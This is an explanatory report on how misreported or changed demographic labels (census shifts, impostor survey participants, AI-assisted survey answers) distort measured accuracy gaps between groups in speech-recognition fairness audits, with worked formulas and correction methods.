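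Comparisons across years are the most vulnerable to changed answers, because a group can keep its name and size while its members change. Suppose an evaluator tests the same speech recogniser on the same 1,000 people in 2024 and 2026 and asks for their ethnicity each time. In each year, 100 people choose "Mixed", but only 60 choose it both times. The recogniser gets 8% of those 60 people's words wrong. Its error rate is 12% for the 40 who choose "Mixed" only in 2024 and 6% for the 40 who choose it only in 2026. If everyone says the same number of words, the error rate for the Mixed group falls from 9.6% to 7.2%, although neither the recogniser nor anyone's speech has changed.

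A redesigned form can have the same effect. In the 2021 census, the ONS moved "British" to the top of the list of national identities in England, where "English" had been. More people then identified as British and fewer as English, and the ONS thinks the new order was probably part of the reason. It also added a search function to the online form for people writing in their ethnic group, and believes this encouraged more people to do so.

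Evaluators comparing a new version of a model with an old one can avoid this problem by running both on the same recordings with the same labels. Some labels may still be wrong, but the errors are the same for both versions, so people moving between categories can't explain a change in the results. If evaluators need new recordings, comparing only the more stable groups is safer. Simpson and colleagues recommend 12 of the census categories for comparisons between 2001 and 2011, in each of which more than half of the people kept their label. That is a low threshold, since it admits the White and Black African group, where more than two in five people changed theirs.

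## How often do participants claim an identity that is not theirs?

Participants in paid research can earn money by giving a false answer, whereas most people who change their answers between censuses gain nothing by it. For example, if a study pays $2 and accepts only people aged 50 or over, a 33-year-old can earn the $2 only by lying about her age. If she says she is 52, the researcher stores a false label.

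### A survey with no reason to lie, then a study with one

Sharpe Wessling, Huber and Netzer (2017), in *MTurk Character Misrepresentation*, measured how often participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk) claim a false identity. They already had reason to suspect this because, in two studies that one of them had worked on, 17% of the people in a study of lung cancer treatments for smokers over 50 had also taken a study of shoulder injuries for athletes under 35.

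The researchers first recruited 1,108 American workers for up to eight surveys on subjects such as personality, morals and possessions. These surveys also asked for demographic details, but nobody's pay depended on the answers. The researchers then offered the same workers paid studies that were open only to certain people and began with a screening question. Anyone who got in by contradicting their earlier answer counted as an impostor. A consent form had warned the workers that researchers might link their answers from different surveys.

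| Who could take the paid study | Share of the original group who qualified | Impostors among paid respondents | Changed their answer when there was no screening question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 49% | 25% of 141 | 0% of 154 |
| People aged 50 or over | 13% | 43% of 141 | 0% of 144 |
| People raised Catholic | 30% | 39% of 120 | 4% of 138 |
| Owners of a dog or a cat | 70% | 24% of 378 | Not tested |
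| Owners of a dog and a cat | 19% | 71% of 123 | Not tested |
| Kayak owners | 7% | 83% of 146 | 4% of 96 |

The gender result is the most convincing, because the researchers randomly assigned workers to a version with or without the screening question and ran both at the same time. For age, religion and kayaks, they ran the version with the question first, then excluded everyone who had taken it from the version without. That removed the known impostors, so it is less surprising that the remaining workers were consistent.

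The table gives impostors as a share of paid respondents, which is much higher than the share of people who lied among those who could have. In the study by Sharpe Wessling and colleagues, about 61 of roughly 870 workers under 50, or 7%, lied about being 50. Some of the 870 probably never saw the invitation, which would make the share higher among those who did. The researchers estimate the share at 49%, but they get this by dividing the 43% of paid respondents who lied by the 87% of the original group who were under 50, and those percentages describe different sets of people.

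Chandler and Paolacci (2017), in *Lie for a Dime*, also found substantial misreporting in four MTurk studies. Some participants lied to meet an openly stated requirement. Others worked out what to say from being turned away once or from taking similar studies. CloudResearch, a company that recruits participants for online studies, describes a task "for men only" in which 44% of the people who entered had previously reported being female.

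People seem to be much more truthful when nothing depends on their answer. CloudResearch reports that among more than 80,000 MTurk workers, 98.9% of answers about gender and 98.2% of answers about race were consistent across studies. The company sells access to such workers, but its gender figure is close to the 98.2% that Johnson and Ryan found. However, in *Who are you?*, Kuselias (2020) gave one group of online workers two similar surveys and found substantial inconsistency in the identities they reported.

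### What impostors do once they are in

The impostors in the study for over-50s were 33 on average. Only 8% of them chose "none" when offered fibre supplements, compared with 25% of the people who really were 50 or over. In the study for women, which offered a choice of phone cases, the male impostors liked pink cases more than the women did, whereas men who took part openly as men strongly disliked them. A man who poses as a woman to rate a chatbot might likewise give the answers he imagines a woman would give.

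The usual quality checks did not detect the male impostors. None of the 35 failed the attention check, compared with 4.7% of the women. The impostors also spent about as long on the study as the women did, and earlier clients had approved just as much of their work. Attention checks catch people who don't read the questions, but impostors have to read them carefully to qualify for the study.

### Why rare groups suffer most

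Suppose a pool has 10,000 people and 200 of them, or 2%, belong to the group an evaluator wants. If all 200 take part and only 3% of the other 9,800 lie to qualify, 294 of the 494 participants, or about 60%, are impostors.

If p is the group's share of the pool and l is the share of everyone else who lie, then:

impostors' share of participants = (1 − p) × l ÷ (p + (1 − p) × l)

| Group's share of the pool | Impostors' share of participants if 3% of the rest lie |
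|---|---|
| 50% | 3% |
| 10% | 21% |
| 2% | 60% |
| 0.5% | 86% |

The formula assumes that every genuine member takes part. If some don't, the impostors' share is higher. Intersectional groups, such as Native American women over 60, usually fall near the bottom of this table.

### Pew's trap questions

Opt-in surveys recruit people who sign up to answer questions for small rewards. *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026) describes how the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, tested ways of finding "bogus" respondents among 11,114 US adults in an opt-in survey from November 2024. Bogus respondents make no effort to answer truthfully and only want to finish and collect the reward. Some of them pretend to be people they are not, while others just click through the questions.

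Pew asked about four things that almost nobody could truthfully claim. Of the respondents, 6% said they used Fizzypress, a social media platform that Pew had made up, and 9% said they had received payments in 2023 from a railroad agency that closed in 1920. Ten percent said they had been to the International Space Station, and 8% said they had served on a Polar-class icebreaker, of which the United States built only two. In all, 1,963 people (18%) said yes to at least one of the four, and Pew flagged them as bogus.

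The share was 22 percentage points higher among people who said they were Hispanic than among non-Hispanic white people. It was also especially high among people who said they were 18 to 29. Bogus respondents probably claim to belong to these groups, in many cases falsely, and Mercer stresses that the result doesn't mean young or Hispanic people are poor respondents. An evaluator who reacted by distrusting Hispanic participants would penalise the people whom the false claims misrepresent.

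Mercer suggests two reasons for the pattern. Researchers want to recruit young people and Hispanic people, so claiming to be young or Hispanic improves the chance of qualifying for a survey. Surveys also often ask about Hispanic origin with a yes-or-no question, and bogus respondents tend to say yes to everything. Pew's survey had no demographic quotas, so nobody needed to be Hispanic to take it, though respondents may not have known that. The form may also have contributed, because its list of birth years began at 2006 and inattentive people tend to choose answers near the top. Somebody who picked the top answer to both the birth-year and Hispanic-origin questions would have been recorded as an 18-year-old Hispanic person without intending to misreport their identity.

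Mercer had no independent record of anyone's ethnicity, so the 22 points don't tell us how many people were wrongly labelled as Hispanic.

Pew also tried keeping only respondents it could match to a voter file, a commercial database of nearly all registered voters, but this made the data worse. Only 49% of respondents agreed to give their name and address, and Pew found 73% of those in the file, which left 3,977 people. Matching raised the share who had said yes to at least 10 of 15 yes-or-no questions, a sign of bogus answering, from 7% to 12% overall and from 10% to 25% among young adults.

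The people who refused to give their details were more reliable. Only 3% of them had said yes ten or more times, compared with 12% of those who agreed. Some bogus respondents gave details that matched a real voter, who may have been someone else. Removing the people who failed the trap questions worked better, cutting the share who said yes ten or more times to 1%. This is partly because the trap questions and the count of yes answers both pick out people who say yes to everything, but removing these people also reduced the share of irrelevant or meaningless answers to an open question from 12% to 7%.

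### AI-generated answers

Participants can now use AI to complete surveys and rating tasks. If an AI agent, a program that can operate a web browser, fills in a whole survey, the demographic label doesn't describe anyone. If a person asks a chatbot which of two answers is more helpful and copies its choice, the label may be true, but the judgement is the chatbot's.

The best evidence on copied answers comes from Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*. They compared the ChatGPT histories and Prolific records of 408 people who worked on Prolific, the recruitment platform, and used ChatGPT at least weekly. ChatGPT had contributed to 1% of their 712,930 submissions between December 2022 and February 2026, with no detectable increase over time. Earlier estimates, many of them for a single type of task, ranged from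 0% to 35%.

Although 68% of the workers had used ChatGPT for a study at least once, 21 of them accounted for 64% of the affected submissions. The average of 1% can therefore understate the problem in a small group, since one heavy user among 20 raters would be 5% of the group. About half of the affected submissions included ratings, multiple-choice answers or other fixed responses, which Prolific's detector for AI-written text does not check. Researchers paid for 99.6% of them, including all 60 where the instructions were known to prohibit AI.

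The true rate could be higher, because most of these workers also used other chatbots, whose records Sehgal and colleagues did not have. It could also be lower, because people who use ChatGPT every week are probably more likely than others to use it when taking part in studies. Answers written by chatbots may hide differences between groups. *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* (2025) found that AI-written answers were more alike and more positive than human ones, especially when describing social groups.

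Estimates of how many participants are AI agents vary much more. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, a 2026 study led by Andrew Gordon of Prolific, found that AI agents made up no more than 1% of participants on most platforms, according to Sehgal and colleagues. The figure for MTurk was about 16%, according to *AI Chatbot Integrity, AAPOR 2026 and AI Day for Federal Statistics* (2026). Gordon told Retraction Watch, which reports on problems in research, that the study's detector caught all 125 test surveys completed by AI and wrongly flagged none of 124 completed by people.

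*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* used different tests. Between 6% and 41% of participants on seven platforms failed them, compared with 2.4% of people who took them in person. Some online participants may have failed because they paid less attention at home than they would have in front of a researcher. However, Gordon's team tried its detector on only five AI systems, and the detector might miss others. Until someone runs both sets of tests on the same participants, evaluators can't assume that either estimate applies to their own study.

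One person can also pose as several participants without using AI. *Is Crowdsourcing a Puppet Show?* (2025) estimates that between 33% and 56.4% of the accounts in two MTurk studies were probably "puppets", accounts that one person operated alongside others. That person could report a different ethnicity on each account.

### Recorded voices and identity checks

Most of the evidence on impostors comes from typed surveys on MTurk, which has a particularly poor reputation. Kay (2025) concludes that data from it "simply cannot be trusted". The 2017 figures of 25% and 43% are good evidence that people lie when lying earns them money, but they aren't estimates of the rate on other platforms or in studies that record speech.

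Asking participants to record their voices may deter some false claims, because recording takes more effort than ticking boxes and a listener might notice a man who claims to be a woman. But few listeners could tell a 45-year-old from a 52-year-old, and no listener could tell where a speaker's grandparents came from. An evaluator who rejected every voice that didn't seem to match its label would also wrongly exclude some participants, with trans women with low voices among the most likely, and would be replacing self-reported labels with observed ones.

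Having to speak doesn't deter every impostor. *Engagement and Influence of Food-Related Videos on Social Media* reports seven suspected impostors in its first two online focus groups in Britain. Some seemed not to know British supermarkets, or were reluctant to appear on camera. *Symptom Management Following Radioactive Iodine Treatment in Adults With Thyroid Cancer* reports 29 impostors after the researchers advertised on Facebook. Open advertisements attract people whom no platform has vetted, so these cases probably overstate the risk for an established panel. The researchers also relied on suspicion to identify impostors. *Navigating the challenges of imposter participants in online qualitative research* warns that genuine participants can show any one of the usual signs, and advises looking for several together.

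According to *Using Normative Language When Describing Scientific Findings*, the platform Prolific verifies each participant's email address, phone number and identity, for example with a driving licence or passport. A passport confirms date of birth and legal sex, but an American one does not record ethnicity, first language or gender identity. An evaluator using a verified panel can therefore be fairly confident about participants' ages but must still take their word for their ethnicity. Moss explains in *A Front Row Seat to the Data Quality Crisis in Online Research* that some people rent verified accounts, so even the age may be someone else's.

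Stored profiles protect against false claims in a different way. People who join Prolific answer most demographic questions before they know which studies will use the answers, much like the workers in the first stage of the 2017 experiments. Prolific participants may still guess that some groups get more invitations.

### The 105 Native American speakers in Fair-Speech

Of the 593 people in Fair-Speech, 105 (17.7%) have the label "Native American, American Indian, or Alaska Native". In the 2020 census, about 1% of Americans chose that category alone, and about 3% chose it alone or with another race. At 3%, a group of this size would include only about 18 people with that label.

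Quotas could explain the difference. Only 21% of the speakers are white, and there are 22 Pacific Islanders where a random sample would have about three, so Meta may well have recruited some groups deliberately. People of mixed heritage may also account for a few of the labels, since each speaker is listed under only one ethnicity and someone with a Native American grandparent might have chosen "Native American". Some speakers may also have misreported their ethnicity, either on purpose or by accident, for example by taking "Native American" to mean anyone born in America.

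These explanations can overlap, because a quota gives people a reason to lie. If recruiters advertised for Native American speakers in a pool that was 3% Native American, and 3% of the others lied to join, about half of the recruits would be impostors. There is no evidence that this happened, but Veliche and colleagues don't say whether they used quotas, and they report no check of the labels. When Herron and colleagues re-analysed the data, they removed noisy recordings and speakers with extreme error rates but took the ethnicity labels as given.

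The error rates don't show whether the 105 speakers who identified as Native American really are, either. Whisper large-v2 got 4.12% of words wrong for this group and 3.96% for white speakers. The recogniser may work about equally well for Native Americans and white speakers, or many of the 105 may be white.

### Remedies and what they cost

The most effective remedy is to stop rewarding the lie. An evaluator can accept and pay everyone, then sort the results by label. This is cheap for comparing men with women but expensive for a rare group. Sharpe Wessling and colleagues put the cost of a 15-minute study in 2016 at about $2 per person on MTurk and $20 through a commercial panel. At those prices, an evaluator who wants 100 members of a group that makes up 2% of the pool could choose between:

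| Method | Approximate cost |
|---|---|
| Give the full study to 5,000 people and use 100 of them | $10,000 |
| Buy 100 participants from a commercial panel | $2,000, and usually more for a rare group |
| Give 5,000 people a ten-cent survey, then invite the 100 who qualify | $700 |

Sharpe Wessling and colleagues recommend the ten-cent survey, kept separate from the main study, with the screening question hidden among others so that participants can't tell which answer leads to more work. Hiding the question inside the main study is less effective because people who fail can try again. In an earlier study of burger customers, 149 of the 1,754 people who passed the screening needed more than one attempt.

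Careless mistakes are a problem even when nobody lies. If 0.5% of the 4,900 people outside the group tick the wrong box, about 25 of them will join the 100 genuine members, making up a fifth of those who appear to belong to the group. Asking again in the main study would catch most of these mistakes, but it would also flag people who sincerely change their answer, so a mismatch alone does not justify withholding payment.

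Trap questions sometimes catch people who give the same false answer each time they are asked. *Using Normative Language When Describing Scientific Findings* asked people whether they had visited or done business with Latveria, a fictional country in Marvel comics. Experienced participants learn to recognise such questions, so researchers have to keep writing new ones. A badly written trap question can also confuse honest people.

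Asking for proof can drive honest people away, as Pew found with names and addresses. One of the 2017 researchers sought people who had written more than ten Yelp reviews. Almost 900 began the study, and all but 33 left when asked for a screenshot. Many of those who left were probably impostors, but some may have objected to the request or not known how to take a screenshot.

Researchers can collect less personal information by using a short test of the characteristic. The thyroid cancer researchers began asking people to name the hospital or clinic that had treated them. An evaluator could ask self-described native speakers of Spanish to describe a picture in Spanish. Ethnicity has no such test, so the main protection is how the study recruits people. Publishing the wording of the advertisement, any quotas and the number of people who failed the screening would let readers judge how much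 reason participants had to lie.

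## How far do wrong labels distort a measured gap?

Wrong labels usually make a gap between groups look smaller than it is, because some members of each group end up in the other group's results. They can also exaggerate a gap, or create one where none exists, if the system works unusually well or badly for mislabeled people.

### Errors unrelated to performance

Suppose 500 people from group A and 9,500 from group B test a speech recogniser, and everyone says the same number of words. The recogniser gets 20% of words wrong for A and 10% for B, so the true gap is 10 percentage points. By accident, 5% of A tick the box for B, and 2% of B tick the box for A.

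| | Really A | Really B | Share with the right label | Measured error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled A | 475 | 190 | 71.4% | 17.1% |
| Labelled B | 25 | 9,310 | 99.7% | 10.0% |

The measured gap is only 7.1 points, because more than a quarter of the people labelled A belong to B. The general rule is:

measured gap = true gap × (share of labelled A who are A + share of labelled B who are B − 1)

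To derive it, let a and b be the true error rates of groups A and B, p the share of people labelled A who are in group A, and q the share of people labelled B who are in group B. The error rate for people labelled A is then pa + (1 − p)b, and the rate for people labelled B is (1 − q)a + qb. Subtracting the second from the first gives (p + q − 1)(a − b). In the example, p + q − 1 is about 0.71. If p + q = 1, the measured gap is zero because both labelled groups contain the same mix of A and B.

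The rule assumes that, within each true group, the recogniser does equally well on average for people who ticked the right box and those who ticked the wrong one. If so, wrong labels can hide a gap between two groups but can't create one, because a true gap of zero stays zero whatever it is multiplied by.

In *Noise-tolerant fair classification*, Lamy, Zhong and colleagues (2019) derived this rule for people who train models to treat groups equally. With the labels in the example, a developer who wanted a true gap of at most 2 points would have to get the measured gap down to 1.4 points. Economists have known for decades that wrong labels shrink differences, a result that *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) credits to Aigner.

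### Small groups and large samples

The same rates of error do much more damage when one group is small. In each row of this table, 5% of A tick B and 2% of B tick A:

| A's share of participants | Share of labelled A who are A | A true gap of 10 points appears as |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 98% | 9.3 points |
| 20% | 92% | 9.1 points |
| 5% | 71% | 7.1 points |
| 1% | 32% | 3.2 points |

Almost all the distortion comes from mistakes by members of the larger group, B. When A is 5% of participants, preventing every mistake by members of B would raise the measured gap from 7.1 points to almost 10, while preventing every mistake by members of A would raise it only to 7.2. An evaluator with limited time should therefore check the people who ticked the box for A, since they include the members of B who ticked the wrong box.

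Collecting more data makes the estimate more precise but doesn't correct the distortion from wrong labels. Suppose the measured gap is 7.1 points, the true gap is 10, and error rates vary between speakers with a standard deviation of 15 points. With 1,000 participants, the 95% confidence interval around the measured gap would run from about 3.4 to 10.8, which includes the true gap. With 10,000 participants, it would run from about 5.9 to 8.3 and exclude the true gap.

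More participants do make it easier to detect that a gap exists. Because the measured gap is smaller than the true one, an evaluator with these labels would need about one and a half times as many people to detect the gap as an evaluator with perfect labels.

### Errors related to performance

Now suppose the recogniser gets 10% of words wrong for everyone except the 190 members of B who ticked A, for whom it gets 30% wrong. These 190 might have limited English and have misread the form, as may have happened with the gender question in the 2021 census. The error rate for people labelled A is (475 × 10% + 190 × 30%) ÷ 665 = 15.7%, and the rate for people labelled B is 10%. The evaluator would report that the recogniser is 5.7 points worse for A. In fact it is slightly worse for B, with a true average of 10.4% against 10% for A.

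With three or more groups, even accidental labelling errors can create a gap. Suppose the error rate is 10% for A, 10% for B and 30% for C, and a fifth of the people labelled B really belong to C. B's measured rate is then 14%, 4 points above A's, although their true rates are equal. *Challenges and pitfalls in analyzing, reporting, and interpreting health effects* lists studies with several categories among the exceptions to the rule that accidental errors make differences look smaller.

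In real data, wrong labels can either shrink or exaggerate a measured gap. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, used records of about 1.85 million North Carolina voters who had reported their own race. They assigned each voter the average car insurance premium for a driver of the same age and gender in the same ZIP code. By self-reported race, Black voters' premiums were $2.66 a month higher than White voters'.

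The researchers then used software to infer each voter's race from their name and address. About 74% of the voters it labelled Black and 86% of those it labelled White had reported the same race. To isolate the effect of mixing the groups, Xin and colleagues assigned each voter the average premium for their self-reported race, then grouped them by inferred race. The gap shrank to $1.71. The two-group rule predicts about $1.59, and the difference comes from the voters of other races.

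But when the researchers used the actual premiums, the gap by inferred race was $3.42, larger than the true one. Both the software's inferences and the premiums depend partly on where people live. The software was more likely to misclassify people in areas with an unusual racial make-up, and its errors were still related to premiums after the researchers allowed for that. This example probably overstates the usual problem, because premiums in these data depended only on ZIP code, age and gender. But an evaluator who knew only that most labels were right could not have predicted whether the errors would shrink or widen the measured gap.

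### Correcting a gap with checked labels

If errors are unrelated to performance, an evaluator who knows p and q can recover the true gap by dividing the measured gap by p + q − 1. In the first example, dividing 7.1 by 0.71 gives the original 10 points. The correction widens the confidence interval from 5.9–8.3 to 8.3–11.7. *Probabilistic Approaches to Better Quantifying the Results of Epidemiologic Studies* notes that, for measurement error in general, statistical correction can remove the bias but makes the estimate more variable.

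To estimate p and q, the evaluator has to check some participants' labels against a more trustworthy source. A random sample of all participants is a poor choice. If the evaluator checked 200 of the 10,000, only about 13 would have ticked A, and the sample would probably include at most one of the 25 members of A who ticked B. *Who Is the Regression About?*, which deals with labels that AI assigns to text, recommends sampling from each labelled group separately and hiding the results from whoever checks the labels, since people who know the results may judge differently.

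Suppose the evaluator checks 100 people who ticked A and finds that 71 belong to group A. The 95% confidence interval for p runs from about 62% to 80%. That uncertainty alone gives a range of 9 to 11.5 points for the corrected gap.

A more trustworthy source for ethnicity is hard to find. A long interview about family background might be better than a tick box, but it is still self-report, so the evaluator often has to assume a range of error rates.

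### Methods for predicted or missing labels

Researchers have developed other methods, mostly in lending and insurance, for cases where nobody asked participants about their group. These methods start from proxies, facts such as a surname or an address that suggest a person's group.

*Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) describes a lender that approves everyone in a rich neighbourhood and nobody in a poor one. The rich neighbourhood has 70 people from group A and 30 from group B, and the poor one has 30 from A and 70 from B. The true approval rates are 70% for A and 30% for B, a gap of 40 points. If an evaluator assigns all residents to their neighbourhood's majority group, the measured rates become 100% and 0%, a gap of 100 points.

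Chen and colleagues propose counting each person as partly in both groups. Everyone in the rich neighbourhood counts as 0.7 of a member of A and 0.3 of a member of B, and the gap comes out at the correct 40 points. Weighting gives the right answer here because neighbours have the same chance of approval whatever their group. When that isn't true, weighting also gives the wrong gap. In about 17 million real mortgage applications, assigning people to a single group overstated the racial gaps in approval, while weighting understated them.

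Weighting is unsuitable for correcting self-reported labels because it assumes that people with the same label have the same error rate, whichever group they really belong to. In the example with 10,000 speakers, the people labelled A are 475 who belong to A, with an error rate of 20%, and 190 who don't, with an error rate of 10%. Treating each of them as 71% A would shrink the measured gap further, from 7.1 points to 6.6.

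Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019), in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, avoid such assumptions by calculating every gap consistent with the data. They combine one dataset that has outcomes and proxies with another that has proxies and true groups, but individuals can't be matched across the two. They show that these data generally can't determine a single gap.

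Suppose each of the same 10,000 speakers gives one command, and the recogniser fails on 20% of A's commands and 10% of B's. The evaluator sees 114 failures among the 665 people labelled A and 936 among the 9,335 labelled B. Checks in a separate study show how many people in each labelled group really belong to A, but not which ones. At one extreme, none of the failures involve members of A. At the other, members of A account for all 114 failures among people labelled A and 25 of the failures among people labelled B. The true gap could therefore be anything from 11 points in A's favour to 18 points against A. Assuming that labelling errors are unrelated to performance narrows this range to a single figure, 10 points against A, but nothing in the data supports that assumption.

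Better proxies or further assumptions narrow the range. *Estimating and Implementing Conventional Fairness Metrics With Probabilistic Protected Features* (2023) gives conditions under which weighting gives a lower limit on the true gap and linear regression gives an upper limit. *Beyond Internal Data* (2025) calculates ranges from separate datasets that each contain only part of the information.

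McCartan, Fisher and Goldin (2023), in *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed*, get a single figure for a racial gap by assuming that surnames are unrelated to the outcome among people of the same race who live in the same place and share other recorded characteristics. In a test on the party registration of North Carolina voters, their method cut the error in estimated racial differences by up to 84%. The assumption is less plausible for speech, because an Indian surname may indicate which region a family comes from, and therefore the speaker's accent.

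*Evaluating Fairness of Machine Learning Models Under Uncertain and Incomplete Information* (Awasthi and Beutel, 2021) reports experiments in which predicting people's groups more accurately didn't always improve the estimate of the gap between them. In an extreme case, where group A is 5% of participants and group B is the rest, labelling everyone B would be 95% accurate but would give no information about A.

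*Robust Optimization for Fairness with Noisy Protected Groups* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2020) gives an upper limit on how unfair a model can really be when it looks fair by the recorded labels. If at most 5% of a group's members have the wrong label, and the labelled group is the same size as the real one, the group's true result can miss the fairness target by up to 5 points. In the example with 10,000 speakers, the labelled group is a third larger than the real one, and the limit rises to about 29 points, too loose to be much use. The paper also gives two ways to train a model to be fair under the worst pattern of label errors the researchers consider plausible.

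| Method | What it assumes | What it returns | What it needs besides the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dividing by p + q − 1 | Errors are unrelated to performance within each true group | One corrected gap | Checked labels for some people in each labelled group |
| Weighting (Chen and colleagues) | People with the same proxies have the same average outcome, whatever their group | One estimated gap | The share of each group among people with the same proxies, for example from a census |
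| Bounds (Kallus and colleagues) | Both datasets describe the same population | A range of possible gaps | A second dataset with proxies and true groups |
| Surnames (McCartan and colleagues) | Surname is unrelated to the outcome once race, place and other recorded facts are the same | One corrected gap | Probabilities of each race, based on surname and address |
| Robust training (Wang and colleagues) | The error rates are known, or at least have a known limit | A trained model | A limit on the error rate, or a small dataset with both true and recorded groups |

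### People who decline to answer

When some people leave a question blank, the measured gap can be wrong even if every remaining label is correct. Suppose an evaluator tests a speech recogniser on 200 speakers from group A and 800 from group B, and the recogniser gets 10% of words wrong for everyone in B. Sixty of the speakers in A are recent immigrants who don't give their ethnicity because they worry about who will see their data. The recogniser gets 25% of words wrong for each of them and 10% for each of the other 140. A's true error rate is therefore 14.5%, but the gap measured from the labelled speakers is zero.

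Dividing by p + q − 1 would not change the measured gap, because both shares are 100%. But the evaluator still has the recordings, which show a 25% error rate for the 60 people without a label. The recogniser would be 4.5 points worse for A if all 60 belonged to A, and 1 point worse for B if they all belonged to B, so the true gap must lie between those figures. If the 60 had left the study when they saw the question, the evaluator would have no recordings of them and no warning of the problem.

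Evaluators sometimes mislabel people who leave a question blank. Lamy and colleagues give the example of a medical form on which healthy patients readily say they have no existing condition, while some patients with one leave the question blank. Counting a blank as "no" would put these patients in the wrong group. An evaluator who asks about disability faces the same risk.

Inferring missing labels from other information, as *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) describes, also risks putting people in the wrong group. When developers use labels to train a model, wrong labels can do more harm than missing ones. *FairSplit* (2026) tests a method for making a classifier of celebrity photographs give different groups positive predictions at similar rates. Without the method, the gap between groups was 52.8 points. With the method, the gap was 28.0 points when 30% of the labels were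 missing and 53.1 points when 30% were wrong. But the researchers removed labels at random, so the result doesn't show that selective refusal is harmless.

### A sensitivity check

An evaluator who can't measure the error rates can still calculate how large they would have to be to change the conclusion. *Quantitative bias analysis for mismeasured variables in health research* explains that the rates can't come from the observed data, so researchers have to specify them in advance, usually on the basis of validation studies. The check has four steps:

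1. Choose a plausible range for m, the share of A who tick B, and f, the share of B who tick A. Earlier studies offer a starting point: about 5% of adults changed their ethnic group in repeat interviews after a census, and 7% of younger workers lied about their age to enter a paid study.
2. For each pair of values, estimate A's true share of participants as (share labelled A − f) ÷ (1 − m − f). Use it to work out p and q, then divide the measured gap by p + q − 1.
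3. Calculate how badly the system would have to perform for the people wrongly labelled A for the true gap to be zero.
4. Repeat the calculation with everyone who declined to answer in A, and then with all of them in B.

In the first example, 6.65% of participants have the label A and the measured gap is 7.1 points. If 5% of A tick B, the second step gives:

| Share of B who tick A | Share of labelled A who are A | Corrected gap |
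|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 7.1 points |
| 1% | 86% | 8.3 points |
| 2% | 71% | 10.0 points |
| 3% | 57% | 12.6 points |
| 4% | 42% | 17.2 points |

If the evaluator doesn't know whether the error rate is 1% or 4%, the true gap could be anywhere from 8 to 17 points, even if errors are unrelated to performance. *First-line opioid agonist treatment as prevention*, a study of people who inject drugs, summarised such a range by drawing error rates at random from plausible values, correcting the data and recalculating the result, with all three steps repeated 10,000 times.

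The third step is to test the assumption about performance. If 2% of B tick A, 190 of the 665 people labelled A are in the wrong group. If there were no true gap, the recogniser would have to get about 35% of those 190 people's words wrong, compared with 10% for everyone else. The evaluator can look among the people labelled A for a cluster of speakers with very high error rates, and listen to their recordings. If there is no such cluster, wrong labels are unlikely to have created the whole gap.

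Before attributing a changed result to labels, the evaluator should also measure how much results vary when the labels stay the same. In *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, Tomar (2025) hid some or all of the group labels from methods for making a model fairer. This changed which method the audit recommended in 37.3% of comparisons. But rerunning the audit with complete labels and a different random seed, which also changed the sample, changed the recommendation in 53.8%. Tomar measured the gaps with the true labels, so the study provides little evidence about how missing labels distort a gap.

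In Fair-Speech, Whisper's error rate was 0.16 points higher for the 105 speakers labeled "Native American, American Indian, or Alaska Native" than for white speakers. Suppose the white speakers' labels are correct, and everyone who falsely claimed to be Native American is white and has an average error rate for white speakers. If half of the 105 are correctly labeled, the true gap is 0.32 points, and if a fifth are, it is 0.8 points. The true gap could be 3 points only if about six of the 105 were correctly labeled. The confidence interval widens in the same proportion as the gap, so if a fifth are correctly labeled, it is five times as wide as the one calculated from the labels.

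## What does a gap between labelled groups show about a model?

Even if every label in Fair-Speech is correct, a gap in error rates between two groups shows only that the recogniser made more errors on one group's recordings in this dataset. It takes more evidence to show that the recogniser would make more errors on that group in the wider population. The strongest claim also needs more evidence, namely that the characteristic on the label, such as being male or Black, causes the errors.

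### The gap in the recordings

Veliche and colleagues reported in 2024 that Whisper large-v2 got 7.91% of words wrong for men and 3.86% for women. The rates were 9.52% for Black speakers and 3.96% for White speakers, and 6.11% for people whose first language was English and 3.78% for everyone else. The language result is surprising because recognisers do worse on non-native speech in most studies.

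Newer recognisers show some of the same gaps. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*, ran nine models on Fair-Speech, including five that use a large language model to turn sound into text. Four of the nine had these word error rates:

| Recogniser | Black | White | Men | Women | First language English | First language Mandarin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
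| Whisper large-v3 | 10.2% | 9.4% | 9.0% | 6.8% | 8.2% | 3.8% |
| Canary-Qwen-2.5B | 11.7% | 4.9% | 9.1% | 4.6% | 7.3% | 4.7% |
| Granite-Speech-8B | 12.1% | 7.6% | 10.1% | 6.4% | 8.7% | 5.6% |
| Qwen3-ASR-1.7B | 8.5% | 2.8% | 6.8% | 3.1% | 5.1% | 4.6% |

All nine models had their highest error rate for Black speakers. Qwen3-ASR-1.7B had the lowest error rate for Black speakers of the nine, but it was still three times its rate for White speakers. Whisper large-v3 had a much smaller gap, mainly because its error rate for White speakers was high. Readers therefore need both groups' error rates as well as the difference between them.

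Figures from different papers may not be comparable even when the model and the recordings are the same. Testing Whisper-small, Veliche and colleagues found error rates of 4.51% for White speakers and 5.05% for speakers aged 46 to 65, while Ginjala and colleagues found 10.5% and 12.8%. The difference presumably comes from how the teams ran the recogniser or scored its output. We therefore can't conclude from the two papers that Whisper got worse for White speakers between version 2 and version 3.

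Researchers also use gaps to judge a technique, which requires more than one trained model. Kolluri, Kampouridis and Shekhar (2026), in *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness*, combined a language model with the part of Whisper large-v2 that processes sound, then removed some of Whisper's 32 layers to reduce the computation the system needs. Removing two layers cut the overall error rate from 21.6% to 21.1% but raised it for Black speakers from 27.2% to 28.1%.

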